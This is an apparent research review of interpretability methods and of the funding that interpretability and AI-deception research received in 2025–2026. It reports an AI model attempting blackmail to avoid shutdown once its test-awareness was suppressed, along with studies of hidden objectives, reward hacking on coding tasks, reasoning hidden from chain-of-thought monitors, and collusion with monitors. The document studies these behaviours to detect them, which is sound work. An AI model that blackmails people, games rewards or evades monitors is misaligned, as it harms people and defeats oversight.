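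In the test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for words about artificial scenarios from the activations. After this, the model stated that it was in a test in 3 percent of responses, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180, up from 0. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, although it still did not attempt blackmail in most cases.

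Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on the model from the auditing game. They checked whether the words "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring tokens at the start of its answers. Both appeared consistently, even on neutral prompts such as a multiplication question, and neither ever appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. They found neither word when they used the logit lens, a simpler technique that skips the matrix J.

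An auditor could therefore have found a clue to the objective without a sparse autoencoder. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew the objective and which two words to count. Most of the other top words were ordinary, such as "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor who didn't know the objective might have overlooked those two.

The clue could also reflect what the model had learned about, rather than what it was trying to do. Gurnee and colleagues examined a second model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fraud" and "trick" appeared after the model had trained on documents describing cheating, before any reinforcement learning on the tasks. Templeton and colleagues had given a similar warning in 2024, that knowing about lies is different from lying.

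The Jacobian lens is a serious competitor to sparse autoencoders for discovery, the use in which Peng and colleagues thought sparse autoencoders had an advantage. Gurnee and colleagues describe dictionaries as expensive to train and note that each latent must then be interpreted. But their own method can only name concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it does not show how those concepts relate to one another. The part of an activation that it describes never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance. They also wrote that the lens might not show a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour.

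In one cross-check, the sparse autoencoder latents most closely aligned with the lens affected the next part of the network more strongly, in some layers, than the lens's own directions did. Gurnee and colleagues took this as a sign that these latents may be closer to the representations the model uses. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary could also describe some of the activity the lens leaves out.

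### Amodei's goal for 2027

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei argued that interpretability was in a race with the growth of AI capabilities. Like Olah in 2021, he believed that developers cannot rule out deception from a model's behaviour alone. He thought AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know so little about how they work.

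He said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. He called this an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably detect tendencies to lie or seek power, among other faults. He urged companies, academics and independent researchers to do more interpretability research, and said much of it does not need huge computing resources.

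His optimism came mainly from attribution graphs and the auditing game, but he acknowledged that much remained to be found. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would make this at most 3 percent of the total. Only about 12 million of the latents in that dictionary were working, which reduces the share to about 1 percent.

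He also compared the future use of interpretability to a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. As Christiano had warned in 2021, training a model against such a scan may remove what the scan detects without fixing the fault.

The 2026 audits are progress towards Amodei's goal, since researchers could see signs of deception and test awareness that the models' answers did not reveal. But "reliably" and "most" are claims about rates. To support them, Anthropic would have to test its methods on many models with different hidden faults, without telling the auditors what the faults were, and count how many the auditors missed. The auditing game tested one model this way. In the 2026 study, two models had implanted faults, but the researchers already knew what those faults were.

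### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objections

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made the opposite case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, which AI Frontiers published on 15 May 2025. They argued that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that people rarely understand such systems by tracing their smallest parts; meteorologists, for example, do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere.

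They also argued that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could describe the model accurately, developers could probably have built a much smaller model.

This is a strong objection to Olah's 2021 goal of fully understanding a modern network, but a weaker one to searching for particular faults, because an auditor doesn't need to understand the whole model. For example, the rabbit latent explained one useful fact about how the model writes poetry, though it left nearly everything else unexplained. The point about unusual cases still applies, since an auditor can't know that the omitted part is harmless.

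Third, they argued from the field's record, listing methods that had raised hopes and then disappointed, and described the returns as "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most, but in one 2020 study the maps barely changed when some of a model's layers were replaced with random values. Identifying the parts of DeepMind's Chinchilla model involved in one task took months, and the explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly. They also cited the poor results of sparse autoencoders on harmful requests.

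Some of these examples are not very relevant. Saliency maps, for instance, aren't meant to explain the computations inside a network, so their failure is weak evidence about mechanistic interpretability. But later work has strengthened this part of the argument. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random sparse autoencoders scored nearly as well as trained ones on some standard measures, a similar kind of failure. Still, "roughly nonexistent" was already too harsh in May 2025, given the attribution graphs, the auditing game and the work on hypothesis generation.

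Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and uses those patterns to change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks had helped to develop it, so he was not a neutral judge. In *AxBench*, a simple direction of this kind (the difference between average activations) steered better than sparse autoencoder latents, which gives their preference some support, though prompting did far better than either. The Jacobian lens also supports their preference to some extent, since it reads whole activations without first explaining the neurons.

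They concluded that the field should receive fewer resources and that people planning for AI safety should assume it will not work out. They also wrote that the attention it gets should depend more on its track record than on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". They did not name the grantmakers. In 2024, at least, the largest funder in the field spent far more on benchmarks for AI agents than on interpretability.

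### Nanda's case for imperfect safeguards

Neel Nanda replied to Amodei's essay in a personal capacity. He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. He now thought that without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor black-box testing would give high confidence that a superintelligent system was safe. He suggested a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability.

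In his view, people who argued for interpretability saw the flaws of black-box methods clearly but overlooked equally serious ones in their own. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders miss things, and there is no ground truth to measure progress against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases, and a capable AI might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them. Above all, it is very hard to prove that something is absent, so failing to find a circuit for deception would mean little, even though finding one would be informative.

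One possible reply is that people could run only the part of a model that they understand. If they understood 99.9 percent of the model, the rest might not matter. Nanda objected that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information that nobody has noticed, for example in the exact values of the latents. Existing methods are also far from 99.9 percent, as OpenAI's test of reconstructions in GPT-4 showed.

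A better reply is that developers put much more effort into making a model's answers sound friendly than into shaping its internal states, so its activations might be less misleading than its words. The test of Sonnet 4.5 is consistent with this, though the advantage could disappear if developers began to train against what they saw in the activations.

Nanda still wanted people to invest in interpretability, as one safeguard among several. The value of adding a safeguard depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the others. Suppose one safeguard misses 20 percent of deceptive actions and another misses 30 percent. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 6 percent. If the second misses everything the first misses, together they still miss 20 percent, the same as the first alone. A white-box method can therefore be worth having even if it is less accurate than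 a black-box one.

He thought linear probes, which take little compute, could screen a model's activity constantly and trigger more intensive checks. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" and described them as a boring technique that works. He thought sparse autoencoders might be useful in slower audits, where they could reveal something unexpected or suggest why a model had behaved strangely. Researchers could then test the suggestion by other means, as Peng and colleagues recommended for headlines.

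The later evidence mostly supports Nanda's position. The 2026 audits revealed things that the models' answers had concealed, so interpretability was useful well before anyone could explain a whole network. The auditors also acknowledged that their method could miss misaligned behaviour, the limitation that worried Nanda most. His argument leaves open how much of the work should involve sparse autoencoders, because probes, steering and the Jacobian lens can each do some of the same job with fewer resources.

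## Coefficient Giving's interpretability funding in 2025 and 2026

The main deadline for Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was 15 April, a few weeks after Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within roughly two months of receiving a full proposal, and it kept the form open until July for applicants it had asked to revise. It could therefore have read most of the test results before choosing many of the grants. Any effect of the results on Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, should appear in the grants it made from then on or in its staff's statements.

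### A total that more than tripled

In November 2025, Jake Mendel wrote that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. The figures come from *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), a forum post that encouraged people to apply for jobs on the team. Alexander Berger gives slightly higher official totals in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026): $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, across more than 200 grants.

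Neither of them divides the total by research area, so the total doesn't show whether interpretability funding rose or fell. The three interpretability grants known to date from 2024 came to $2.8 million, or about 6 percent of Berger's figure for that year. The same share in 2025 would have been nearly $10 million, while another $2.8 million would have been less than 2 percent of the total. Interpretability could also have received nothing, since most of the 21 areas in the 2025 call had little to do with studying a model's internals.

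Berger's explanation for the increase also does not mention interpretability. He wrote that more capable AI models had made experimental safety research more tractable. As a result, he said, progress was now limited mainly by a lack of funding and talent rather than a lack of useful research paradigms. The team responded with the call and a faster approval process for it.

This explanation fits some fields better than others. In interpretability, the call had asked for alternatives to the most widely studied method, which suggests that the grantmakers still thought the field needed better paradigms. More of the new money may have gone to areas where more capable models make experiments more realistic, such as tests of safeguards against a dishonest AI, though Coefficient Giving has not published a breakdown that would confirm this. Its awards to staff at Ohio State University fit the pattern.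 According to *Event Recap* (2026), from TDAI, a data science institute at the university, these awards totalled over $800,000 and funded research on how AI systems generalise badly, how AI agents behave in unintended ways, and how language models might collude with the systems that monitor them.

### The grants on the public record

The grants are better evidence, though few have both a date and a clear purpose. The table lists research grants, probably from 2025, on interpretability or a related subject. Its sources are Open Philanthropy's grant list, the Good Ventures website, and Longterm Wiki's copies of the official descriptions.

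| Aim | Recipient | Amount | Date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying sparse autoencoders, and improving them | UC Berkeley (Emma Pierson) | $499,597 | June 2025 | A three-year study of how advanced AI models behave |
| Interpretability, method not stated | Stanford University (Christopher Potts) | $743,500 | April 2025 | Research on AI interpretability |
| An alternative approach, based on theory | Timaeus | $1,557,000 | Probably early 2025 | Operating expenses |
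| Theory | University of Texas at Austin | Not listed | Probably 2025 | AI safety and computational complexity theory |
| Monitoring | Meridian | $244,614 | Not listed | Keeping a model's written reasoning faithful |

The Berkeley grant is the most informative because its description names sparse autoencoders, unlike those of Open Philanthropy's dated interpretability grants from 2023 and 2024. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior*, the study extends the work on hypothesis generation that Movva led and Pierson co-wrote. One example in that earlier work used restaurant reviews and their star ratings. The method produced the hypothesis that words associated with quick service went with higher ratings.

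In the new project, the texts are prompts and the outcome is whether an AI model gives a harmful response. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the description, the grant also covers technical improvements, such as replacing the original autoencoder with a Matryoshka one or a transcoder. So three months after Google DeepMind's announcement, Open Philanthropy made a three-year commitment to work that applies sparse autoencoders and tries to improve them.

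The grant is weaker evidence of confidence in sparse autoencoders as a way to read a model's internal states. In the original method, the autoencoder works on embeddings of whole texts rather than the activations of the model under study, so researchers could apply it to a commercial model using only prompts and answers. The method is therefore closer to a black-box technique than to the white-box monitoring that Google DeepMind had tested. Its purpose is to discover unknown concepts, which is the use of sparse autoencoders that Peng and colleagues defended at about the same time.

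The project's stated aim is to find properties of prompts that cause harmful responses, but a latent that predicts harmful responses may only be correlated with the cause. For example, prompts that mention chemistry might often get harmful answers because people who ask about chemistry also tend to write long, elaborate requests. To meet its aim, the project will also need to test for causation, which researchers could do by changing one property of a prompt at a time and checking the answers.

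The Stanford grant is weaker evidence of the funder's view of any method. Longterm Wiki records it as a gift for interpretability research led by Potts, with no further detail. Potts co-wrote *AxBench*, in which sparse autoencoders did badly. *AxBench* also introduced a new supervised method, and the gift could pay for more critical tests or for work on methods like that one. The gift is dated April 2025, so Open Philanthropy may have largely decided on it before Google DeepMind's announcement.

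Timaeus works on developmental interpretability, an alternative to dictionary learning. Its grant appears on Open Philanthropy's list among others from around February 2025, so it was probably made too early to be a response to most of the tests. Other records seem to show the same money as two undated grants. The Texas grant is for theory, but its title does not show whether the work is about what happens inside neural networks.

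Meridian's grant is for a different kind of monitoring. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. But a model might learn to hide some of its reasoning in wording that means more than it appears to. Good Ventures' *Meridian — Avoiding Encoded Reasoning in LLMs* describes a one-year project to test several ways of preventing this. The grant came through a call for technical AI safety proposals, evidently the one from 2025. If the methods work, developers could catch some deception by reading text and would depend less on probes or autoencoders.

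No grant on this list is solely for improving sparse autoencoders, finding features another way, or monitoring a model with probes, although the 2025 call invited proposals on all three. There are no known interpretability grants from 2026. The most likely explanation is that the public record is very incomplete.

### How much is missing

Coefficient Giving's database appears to omit many of its technical AI safety grants from 2025. According to Berger's letter, the technical team made more than 200 grants that year. The database lists about 230 in the two funds that cover AI safety, but those funds also pay for policy work and training. Of 25 consecutive grants on Open Philanthropy's list from about the start of the year, at least ten were for policy, governance or training. If that proportion held all year, at most about 140 of the 230 were technical, so by this rough estimate at least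 60 technical grants are missing.

Some interpretability grants can't be identified from their titles. The one grant that names sparse autoencoders is titled "Study on Frontier Model Behavior", so anyone who sorted the database by title, as Thomas Barnes mostly did in 2024, would have missed it.

General support is even harder to divide. For example, FAR.AI announced its 2025 funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient Giving was one of five principal supporters, but the announcement does not give its share. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and to start a technical governance division. Interpretability is one of several subjects it has worked on, and the announcement puts more emphasis on robustness, deception and formal arguments that a system is safe.

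Training grants add to the uncertainty. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* reports that in May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $23,648,000 over two years for MATS, a mentorship programme that teaches interpretability among other fields. If only 6 percent of the grant supports interpretability, that exceeds the Berkeley and Stanford grants combined. A separate team makes these training grants, so they probably do not count towards the $157 million. They include a small grant, with no clear date, for an online course on mechanistic interpretability and free videos, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development*. Open Philanthropy had sought applications for courses on topics relevant to its grantmaking, so it evidently still wanted more people to learn interpretability, whichever methods they later used.

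The two-year grant made to Atticus Geiger's group in September 2024 would normally run until autumn 2026, so Coefficient Giving was still paying for interpretability research it had chosen before the negative results of 2025.

### Mendel's influence on what the team funded

A comment under Mendel's post gives the best public account of why interpretability grants changed in number. A fellow grantmaker wrote that if Mendel had not joined, the team's grants in interpretability and theory would have been "fewer in number and less impactful". The commenter was probably Max Nadeau or Peter Favaloro, who ran the 2025 call with Mendel, because the comment imagines its author having to write the call's interpretability and theory sections instead. (This is an inference.)

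According to the comment, Mendel's knowledge affected the grants in three ways. First, he helped write those sections, which brought in better proposals, and he could suggest improvements to applicants or think of new projects himself. Second, he could judge proposals faster and was more comfortable defending them to colleagues, so the team made more grants, in more varied areas. Third, he was better at telling good proposals from bad ones. The commenter credited him with funding "dozens of projects", many by researchers who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety.

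Staffing can raise or lower interpretability funding even if the funder's expectations of the field stay the same. This makes the effect of the test results harder to isolate, because Mendel joined in November 2024 and the main negative results appeared soon after, between January and March 2025. If the results made Open Philanthropy more cautious about interpretability while his arrival let it make more grants there, the two effects would have partly cancelled out, and neither would be visible from the number of grants alone.

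Mendel's post supports a similar reading of areas that receive little money. He called the team's strategy "underdeveloped" and wrote that when the team neglects some kind of work, there is a good chance that it lacks the time to think about that work or the expertise to judge proposals. At the time, the team had only three people investigating grants, or more than $45 million per person. It wanted to hire three or four more but was not sure it would find enough suitable candidates. When Mendel was offered his job, no other candidate was still under consideration.

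A specialist's background still doesn't reliably predict what he funds. Mendel's main example of his own influence was a conversation that began with a request for $10,000 of computing and ended with a $1 million grant, about twice the size of the Berkeley grant. The grant was for formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what it should.

Mendel and his colleague were both trying to recruit people, so they had a reason to stress how much one grantmaker can achieve. But an outside critic in the same discussion, who had spoken to Coefficient Giving three times, also thought the limit was grantmakers' technical knowledge. The critic believed the organisation could fund the work that some experienced alignment researchers most wanted, but mostly didn't because few of its grantmakers understood the technical problems well enough. The critic named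 Mendel as one who understood a fair amount.

Mendel was working on an alternative to sparse autoencoders two months before Google DeepMind's announcement. In June 2024, he posted *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* on the forum LessWrong, under the username jake_mendel. The post is about structure in the arrangement of features that superposition does not explain. On 25 January 2025, less than two weeks before the call, he and former colleagues at Apollo Research posted *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, which describes a method for taking apart a network's weights instead of its activations. The later results are therefore not needed to explain why the call included an interest in alternatives.

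### Later calls and statements

No known public statement by Coefficient Giving or its staff connects a change in funding to the negative results. One may exist, since comments and recorded talks are difficult to search exhaustively, but it does not appear in the most obvious places. Mendel's November 2025 post discusses at length how his team works but does not assess any interpretability method, and Berger's account of the technical team's year does not discuss the tests either.

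Coefficient Giving's most detailed statement of what it wants from interpretability is still the guide to the 2025 call. The guide remained online in July 2026, under a notice that some of the content may be outdated. The notice also says that the page predates the change of name from Open Philanthropy, so it is probably a general warning for old pages rather than a comment on the guide's advice about sparse autoencoders. But the team warned in the call that its priorities would probably change over time, and no public document shows whether they have.

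There is no known later call for interpretability research either. An AI governance call that Coefficient Giving had opened under its old name, Open Philanthropy, closed in January 2026. In its report on the March 2026 Ohio State event, TDAI said that the two Coefficient Giving programmes accepting applications at any time were for training and for people who wanted to move into AI safety careers. The lack of a call may mean little for interpretability, because the funder finds most of its grants without open applications and could still offer researchers money. Coefficient Giving also wrote that month that some of its teams would focus on starting new organisations that could use large grants in 2027 and 2028.

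Mendel and Nadeau both list interpretability among their areas in MATS's mentoring description, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which suggests that interest continued. Nadeau had also done research in the field, so the team did not depend entirely on Mendel for its knowledge. Their fellows might investigate grants, pitch neglected research to potential applicants, or write a section of a future call after reviewing the literature and interviewing outside experts. The description does not include what the two grantmakers now expect interpretability to achieve, but it shows that they were willing to train people to assess it.

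### Whether the funder changed its mind

It is easy to confuse the claims that Coefficient Giving spent less on interpretability, that it asked for different work, and that it expected less.

Interpretability funding probably didn't fall from its 2024 level. "Dozens" of projects means at least 24, and the 2025 call put typical grants between $50,000 and $5 million. The Berkeley and Stanford grants plus 22 of the smallest typical size would total about $2.3 million, slightly less than the $2.8 million known for 2024. If all 24 were of average size for the team, which was at most $785,000, they would total as much as $19 million. Funding could still have fallen, because some of these projects were theory work and the 2024 figure is a minimum. But Mendel's grants would have to have been unusually small in a year when the team's total more than tripled. The record doesn't show whether interpretability's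 share of the money fell.

The criteria of the 2025 call differ greatly from those of 2021, which is good evidence that the funder asked for different work. But the call came before Google DeepMind's announcement, and Mendel's research suggests that he already had doubts of his own. Later grants do not show a second change. The clearest case is the Berkeley project, which fits the criteria already in the call. Its funding also supports improving the autoencoders, which shows that the funder preferred alternatives but did not exclude work on autoencoders.

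The claim that the funder came to expect less from sparse autoencoders is the hardest to judge, because there is no earlier statement of Open Philanthropy's expectations. Olah's 2021 text came too early to provide one, and the funder published no assessment of the method in 2023 or 2024, when enthusiasm was greatest. The mixed assessment in the 2025 call was less hopeful than the mood at some AI companies a year earlier, but the grantmakers may have held that view all along.

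The evidence on expectations after March 2025 is even weaker. A three-year grant that relies on sparse autoencoders makes it unlikely that the grantmakers thought the method useless. They may still have thought it good for exploring data and poor for monitoring models, a view roughly in line with Peng and colleagues' argument. A new call for proposals would be a better test, since the grantmakers would have to decide whether to keep the request for alternatives and whether to explain their decision.

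## Schmidt Sciences and other funders in 2025 and 2026

Schmidt Sciences invited interpretability proposals in spring 2026, and the terms of the call show what it would accept as success. Coefficient Giving has no known interpretability call from after the tests of early 2025. Schmidt Sciences had also paid for the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which appeared in January 2025, before most of the negative results. There is much less evidence of what the other funders expected.

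### The review that Schmidt Sciences paid for

Sharkey and colleagues thank Schmidt Sciences for funding and for feedback at various stages, so its staff probably knew the main criticisms before publication. The review reflects the views of nearly 30 researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits, not the foundation's policy. Several contributors, including David Bau, Atticus Geiger and Martin Wattenberg, had grants from Open Philanthropy, so the two funders were hearing from some of the same people.

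The review treats sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders together as "sparse dictionary learning". Some of its criticisms are practical. Dictionaries are expensive to train, and nobody knew whether their cost would grow faster or slower than the models. The reconstruction errors were also not just noise. Researchers could predict much of an error's size and direction from the original activation with a linear formula, which suggests that the dictionaries miss something systematic. (It also suggests that better training might recover it.)

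Other criticisms concern the assumptions behind the method. One is that a model represents every concept as a direction. Good evidence supports this for some concepts, but studies of particular models have found exceptions. Another is that sparser descriptions are easier to understand. Feature splitting and absorption suggest this stops being true when training pushes hard enough for sparsity. A dictionary also treats features as an unordered collection, although their relative positions seem to carry meaning.

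The most basic objection is that a dictionary describes activations, while the computation is in the weights. Sharkey and colleagues add that the latents depend on the text used to train the dictionary, which counts against the earlier hope that the method would find a network's fundamental units.

They asked for better theory, including a clearer idea of what a feature is, and for much stricter checks. They thought interpretability researchers had too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. The most demanding check they described was a fair comparison with other methods on real tasks not chosen to favor the technique. They did not think interpretability had to win every such comparison, since a method that came close to a black-box baseline might overtake it with more work, or add something useful when combined with it. They expected the fastest progress if researchers pursued scientific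 and engineering goals at the same time.

They were also unsure that steering was the best use of interpretability researchers' time, because most of machine learning already tries to control what models do. They thought auditing and monitoring for unsafe reasoning were more promising, and that even shallow methods might help with them. For example, a monitor that cannot tell whether a model is deceiving someone or merely recognising deception would raise false alarms, but could still catch real deception.

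### The first safety grants

According to Observer's *Eric Schmidt’s $10 Million Bet on A.I. Safety* (2025), Schmidt Sciences launched a $10 million programme in AI safety science in February 2025 and chose more than two dozen researchers for grants of up to $500,000. Michael Belinsky, who ran the programme, said he wanted "academic research to figure out why some things are systemically unsafe". The programme therefore initially aimed to understand safety failures in general, rather than the computations inside a network.

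Interpretability was a small part of the programme. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* features a project that uses mechanistic interpretability to detect test set contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during training. Most of the other featured projects have titles about subjects such as AI agents, guardrails and cybersecurity.

### The 2026 pilot call

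Schmidt Sciences' interpretability call was public by 23 March 2026, when a UC Santa Cruz office circulated it to researchers in *Open call* (2026). The call offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for one to three years. Proposals were due on 26 May, and Schmidt Sciences promised decisions in the summer. It described the programme as a pilot that might lead to a much larger investment if there were signs of meaningful progress.

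The pilot's only subject is deceptive behaviour in language models. Schmidt Sciences wanted methods for detecting this behaviour and for steering models away from it, along with practical applications of both. It defined deception as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or as the best action. Its examples included stating known falsehoods, leaving out relevant facts, sounding more certain than is justified, flattering the user, and tampering with evidence.

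This definition creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to test a detector. To label an answer as deceptive, a researcher has to know what the model represents internally, which is what the detector is supposed to find out. Simple cases have a way around this. If a model reliably names Jupiter as the largest planet but tells one particular user that it is Saturn, the researcher can reasonably call the second answer a lie. It is much harder to do this for a hidden plan that the model never reveals in any setting. (The difficulty follows from the definition, and Schmidt Sciences does not discuss it in the call.)

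In the call, Schmidt Sciences described interpretability as "uniquely promising" for reducing the risks from deception, but it singled out supervised probes as the best available detectors. It also acknowledged that no detector worked on every kind of deceptive behaviour and that nobody could reliably steer a model to be completely truthful.

Schmidt Sciences named sparse autoencoders once, in the list of topics it would not fund. It excluded research on "SAE objectives that does not evaluate effects on monitoring or steering efficacy". An objective is what the autoencoder is trained to optimise, such as low reconstruction error with few active latents. So a new training penalty that improved this balance would be ineligible on its own, but it could qualify if the researchers showed that it helped people detect deception. Schmidt Sciences therefore did not exclude sparse autoencoders altogether.

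### The standard of proof

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call required applicants in its white-box area to compare their techniques with strong baselines, but not to beat them. Schmidt Sciences went further and sought tools that outperform baselines with no access to a model's weights, as proof that knowledge of the model's internals had made the difference. This was also stricter than the review it had funded, in which Sharkey and colleagues saw value in methods that only came close to the baselines.

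In another respect, the condition is weaker than Open Philanthropy's. A new tool does not have to beat a linear probe, because a probe needs the model's activations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a black-box monitor reading the conversation detects lies with an AUC of 0.80, a classifier built on sparse autoencoder latents scores 0.90, and a linear probe scores 0.95. The classifier would pass Schmidt Sciences' stated test, even though the probe would be the better choice. Open Philanthropy's applicants had to include the strongest white-box method in the comparison, which would have shown that the probe was better. Reviewers at Schmidt Sciences could still ask for that comparison, particularly as the call praises probes.

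Schmidt Sciences set a higher standard for steering. It was especially interested in techniques that beat both prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, and it wanted them shown to work in realistic situations without unintended changes to other behaviour. It also welcomed negative results showing where fine-tuning consistently beats interpretability-based steering.

The excluded topics create a different problem for sparse autoencoders. They include general-purpose auditing and attempts to predict how a model will generalise, unless the researchers explicitly assess the effect on deception. Peng and colleagues had argued that sparse autoencoders are most useful when people don't know what they are looking for. An open-ended search through a model's latents for anything surprising would not fit the pilot, even if that was where the method was most likely to do well.

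### The lie-detection competition and the missing awards

Schmidt Sciences left some room for discovery in a separate competition. Its *AI Interpretability* describes a contest in which red teams would set up deceptive behaviour and blue teams would try to detect it without being told about it in advance. This resembles Anthropic's auditing game, except that the blue teams would know they were looking for deception.

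Schmidt Sciences organised the competition with Cadenza Labs, a research group, and NDIF, which gives researchers remote access to the internals of large open models. Their *Red Team* invited proposals by 31 March 2026 for datasets of "on-policy" lies, which a model produces itself, rather than false statements that a person has written for it. A detector trained on written falsehoods may learn to recognise false sentences instead of a model's decision to lie. Each selected team would receive $10,000 and up to $2,000 for computing, and might receive another $15,000 if it delivered the agreed dataset. Good datasets are useful for both probes and sparse autoencoders, and at these prices they are a cheap way to improve later comparisons.

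There is no known public record of awards from the main pilot. Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions in the summer, but the recent items on its news list, the latest dated 28 October 2026, do not mention any. It may have made the awards without announcing them, so it is too early to say whether any of the money went to sparse autoencoders.

### Manifund and the remaining funders

Manifund has the most detailed record among the remaining funders because it publishes every grant. The best evidence there about sparse autoencoders comes from Neel Nanda, who funded research on improving them from his Manifund budget in 2024. His page gives only approximate dates, but it lists $6,800, probably from mid-2025, for SAELens and other projects by Decode Research. SAELens is a software library for training and studying sparse autoencoders. Nanda also gave $13,000 to TransformerLens, a library for examining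 the internals of language models by any method, and two grants totalling $20,400 for interpretability research in 2026.

These choices fit the March 2025 decision by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind to give improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. His three grants for the method in 2024 totalled $70,000, about ten times the later grant to SAELens. Interpretability was also no longer his largest interest as a donor. He gave $200,000 to Forethought, a research organisation that studies the wider effects of advanced AI, which was several times the combined value of his 2025 and 2026 grants with "interpretability" in the title. Nanda chooses these grants himself, so they do not show what other Manifund regrantors expected.

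The UK AI Security Institute listed interpretability among the research areas in the Alignment Project's first call, which opened in July 2025. The list was long, so interpretability's inclusion is weak evidence of what the institute expected from the field, and it does not show how the project divided its money. Schmidt Sciences also backs the project, so the project is not fully independent of it.

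The Long-Term Future Fund has no known public call, grant or statement specifically about interpretability from 2025 or 2026. It last took a clear position in its report on 2023 and 2024, where it described a higher standard for mechanistic interpretability proposals. By the summer of 2026, it had not published a detailed grants report in a long time.

The same is true of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn's stated funding priorities include liability laws, certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. These are mostly ways to restrict AI rather than to understand it. But the fund often supports organisations' general costs, so some of its money may have reached interpretability researchers without any grant being described as interpretability funding.

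There is also no known public evidence from these years for Longview Philanthropy. The lack of evidence is less informative in its case because some of its grantmaking is confidential.

### Understanding, better methods or a safety task

The funders differed in whether they wanted to fund an explanation of how models work, a better way to find such explanations, or progress on a safety task they had named.

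| Funder | What its calls or grants support |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | All three, with most emphasis on practical tasks in its 2025 call |
| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability pilot | A stated safety task: detecting and reducing deception |
| Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI | Understanding of why models become unsafe |
| Manifund (Nanda's grants) | Shared research tools and small interpretability projects |
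| UK AI Security Institute | Interpretability as one area among many; emphasis unclear |
| Long-Term Future Fund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview | No public evidence specific to interpretability |

Schmidt Sciences has two rows because it ran two calls at almost the same time. The first aim of its 2026 Science of Trustworthy AI programme, as Schmidt Sciences described it, was to characterise and forecast misalignment, including why models still learn goals that fail in new situations. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $5 million per project there, five times the maximum in the interpretability pilot. The foundation was therefore still willing to pay for understanding. It attached a specific task to the money only when the research was about interpretability, perhaps because this was the field where earlier promises had been hardest to check. (That explanation is an inference.)

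Schmidt Sciences differed from Coefficient Giving mainly in what it required of new methods. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) invited researchers to find alternatives to sparse autoencoders, and applicants did not have to solve a practical problem. A proposal to decompose a model's weights, for example, only had to address a known weakness of dictionary learning. Schmidt Sciences was less concerned about which method researchers used, but under its pilot the same proposal would have to show what it contributed to work on deception.

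The two funders would probably also disagree about the Berkeley project that Open Philanthropy funded in June 2025. That project uses sparse autoencoders to study prompts and harmful answers rather than a model's internal reasoning, and harmful answers are not always deceptive. It would therefore be a poor fit for the pilot.

Both funders supported research on AI deception, sometimes by the same people. George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026) reports that both supported Shi Feng's research on how models learn to mislead their human supervisors. Coefficient Giving gave $820,000 to his laboratory and $680,000 to a collaborator at Harvard. The University of Stuttgart's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026) reports that both also funded Thilo Hagendorff's work on deceptive AI agents and on models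 that recognise when someone is testing them.

Both funders have also paid for research on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Stanford University's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award* describes a project to make that reasoning a more accurate account of how a model reached its answer. Coefficient Giving gave $270,000 for a study of whether future models might learn to bypass written reasoning, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD's Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency*.
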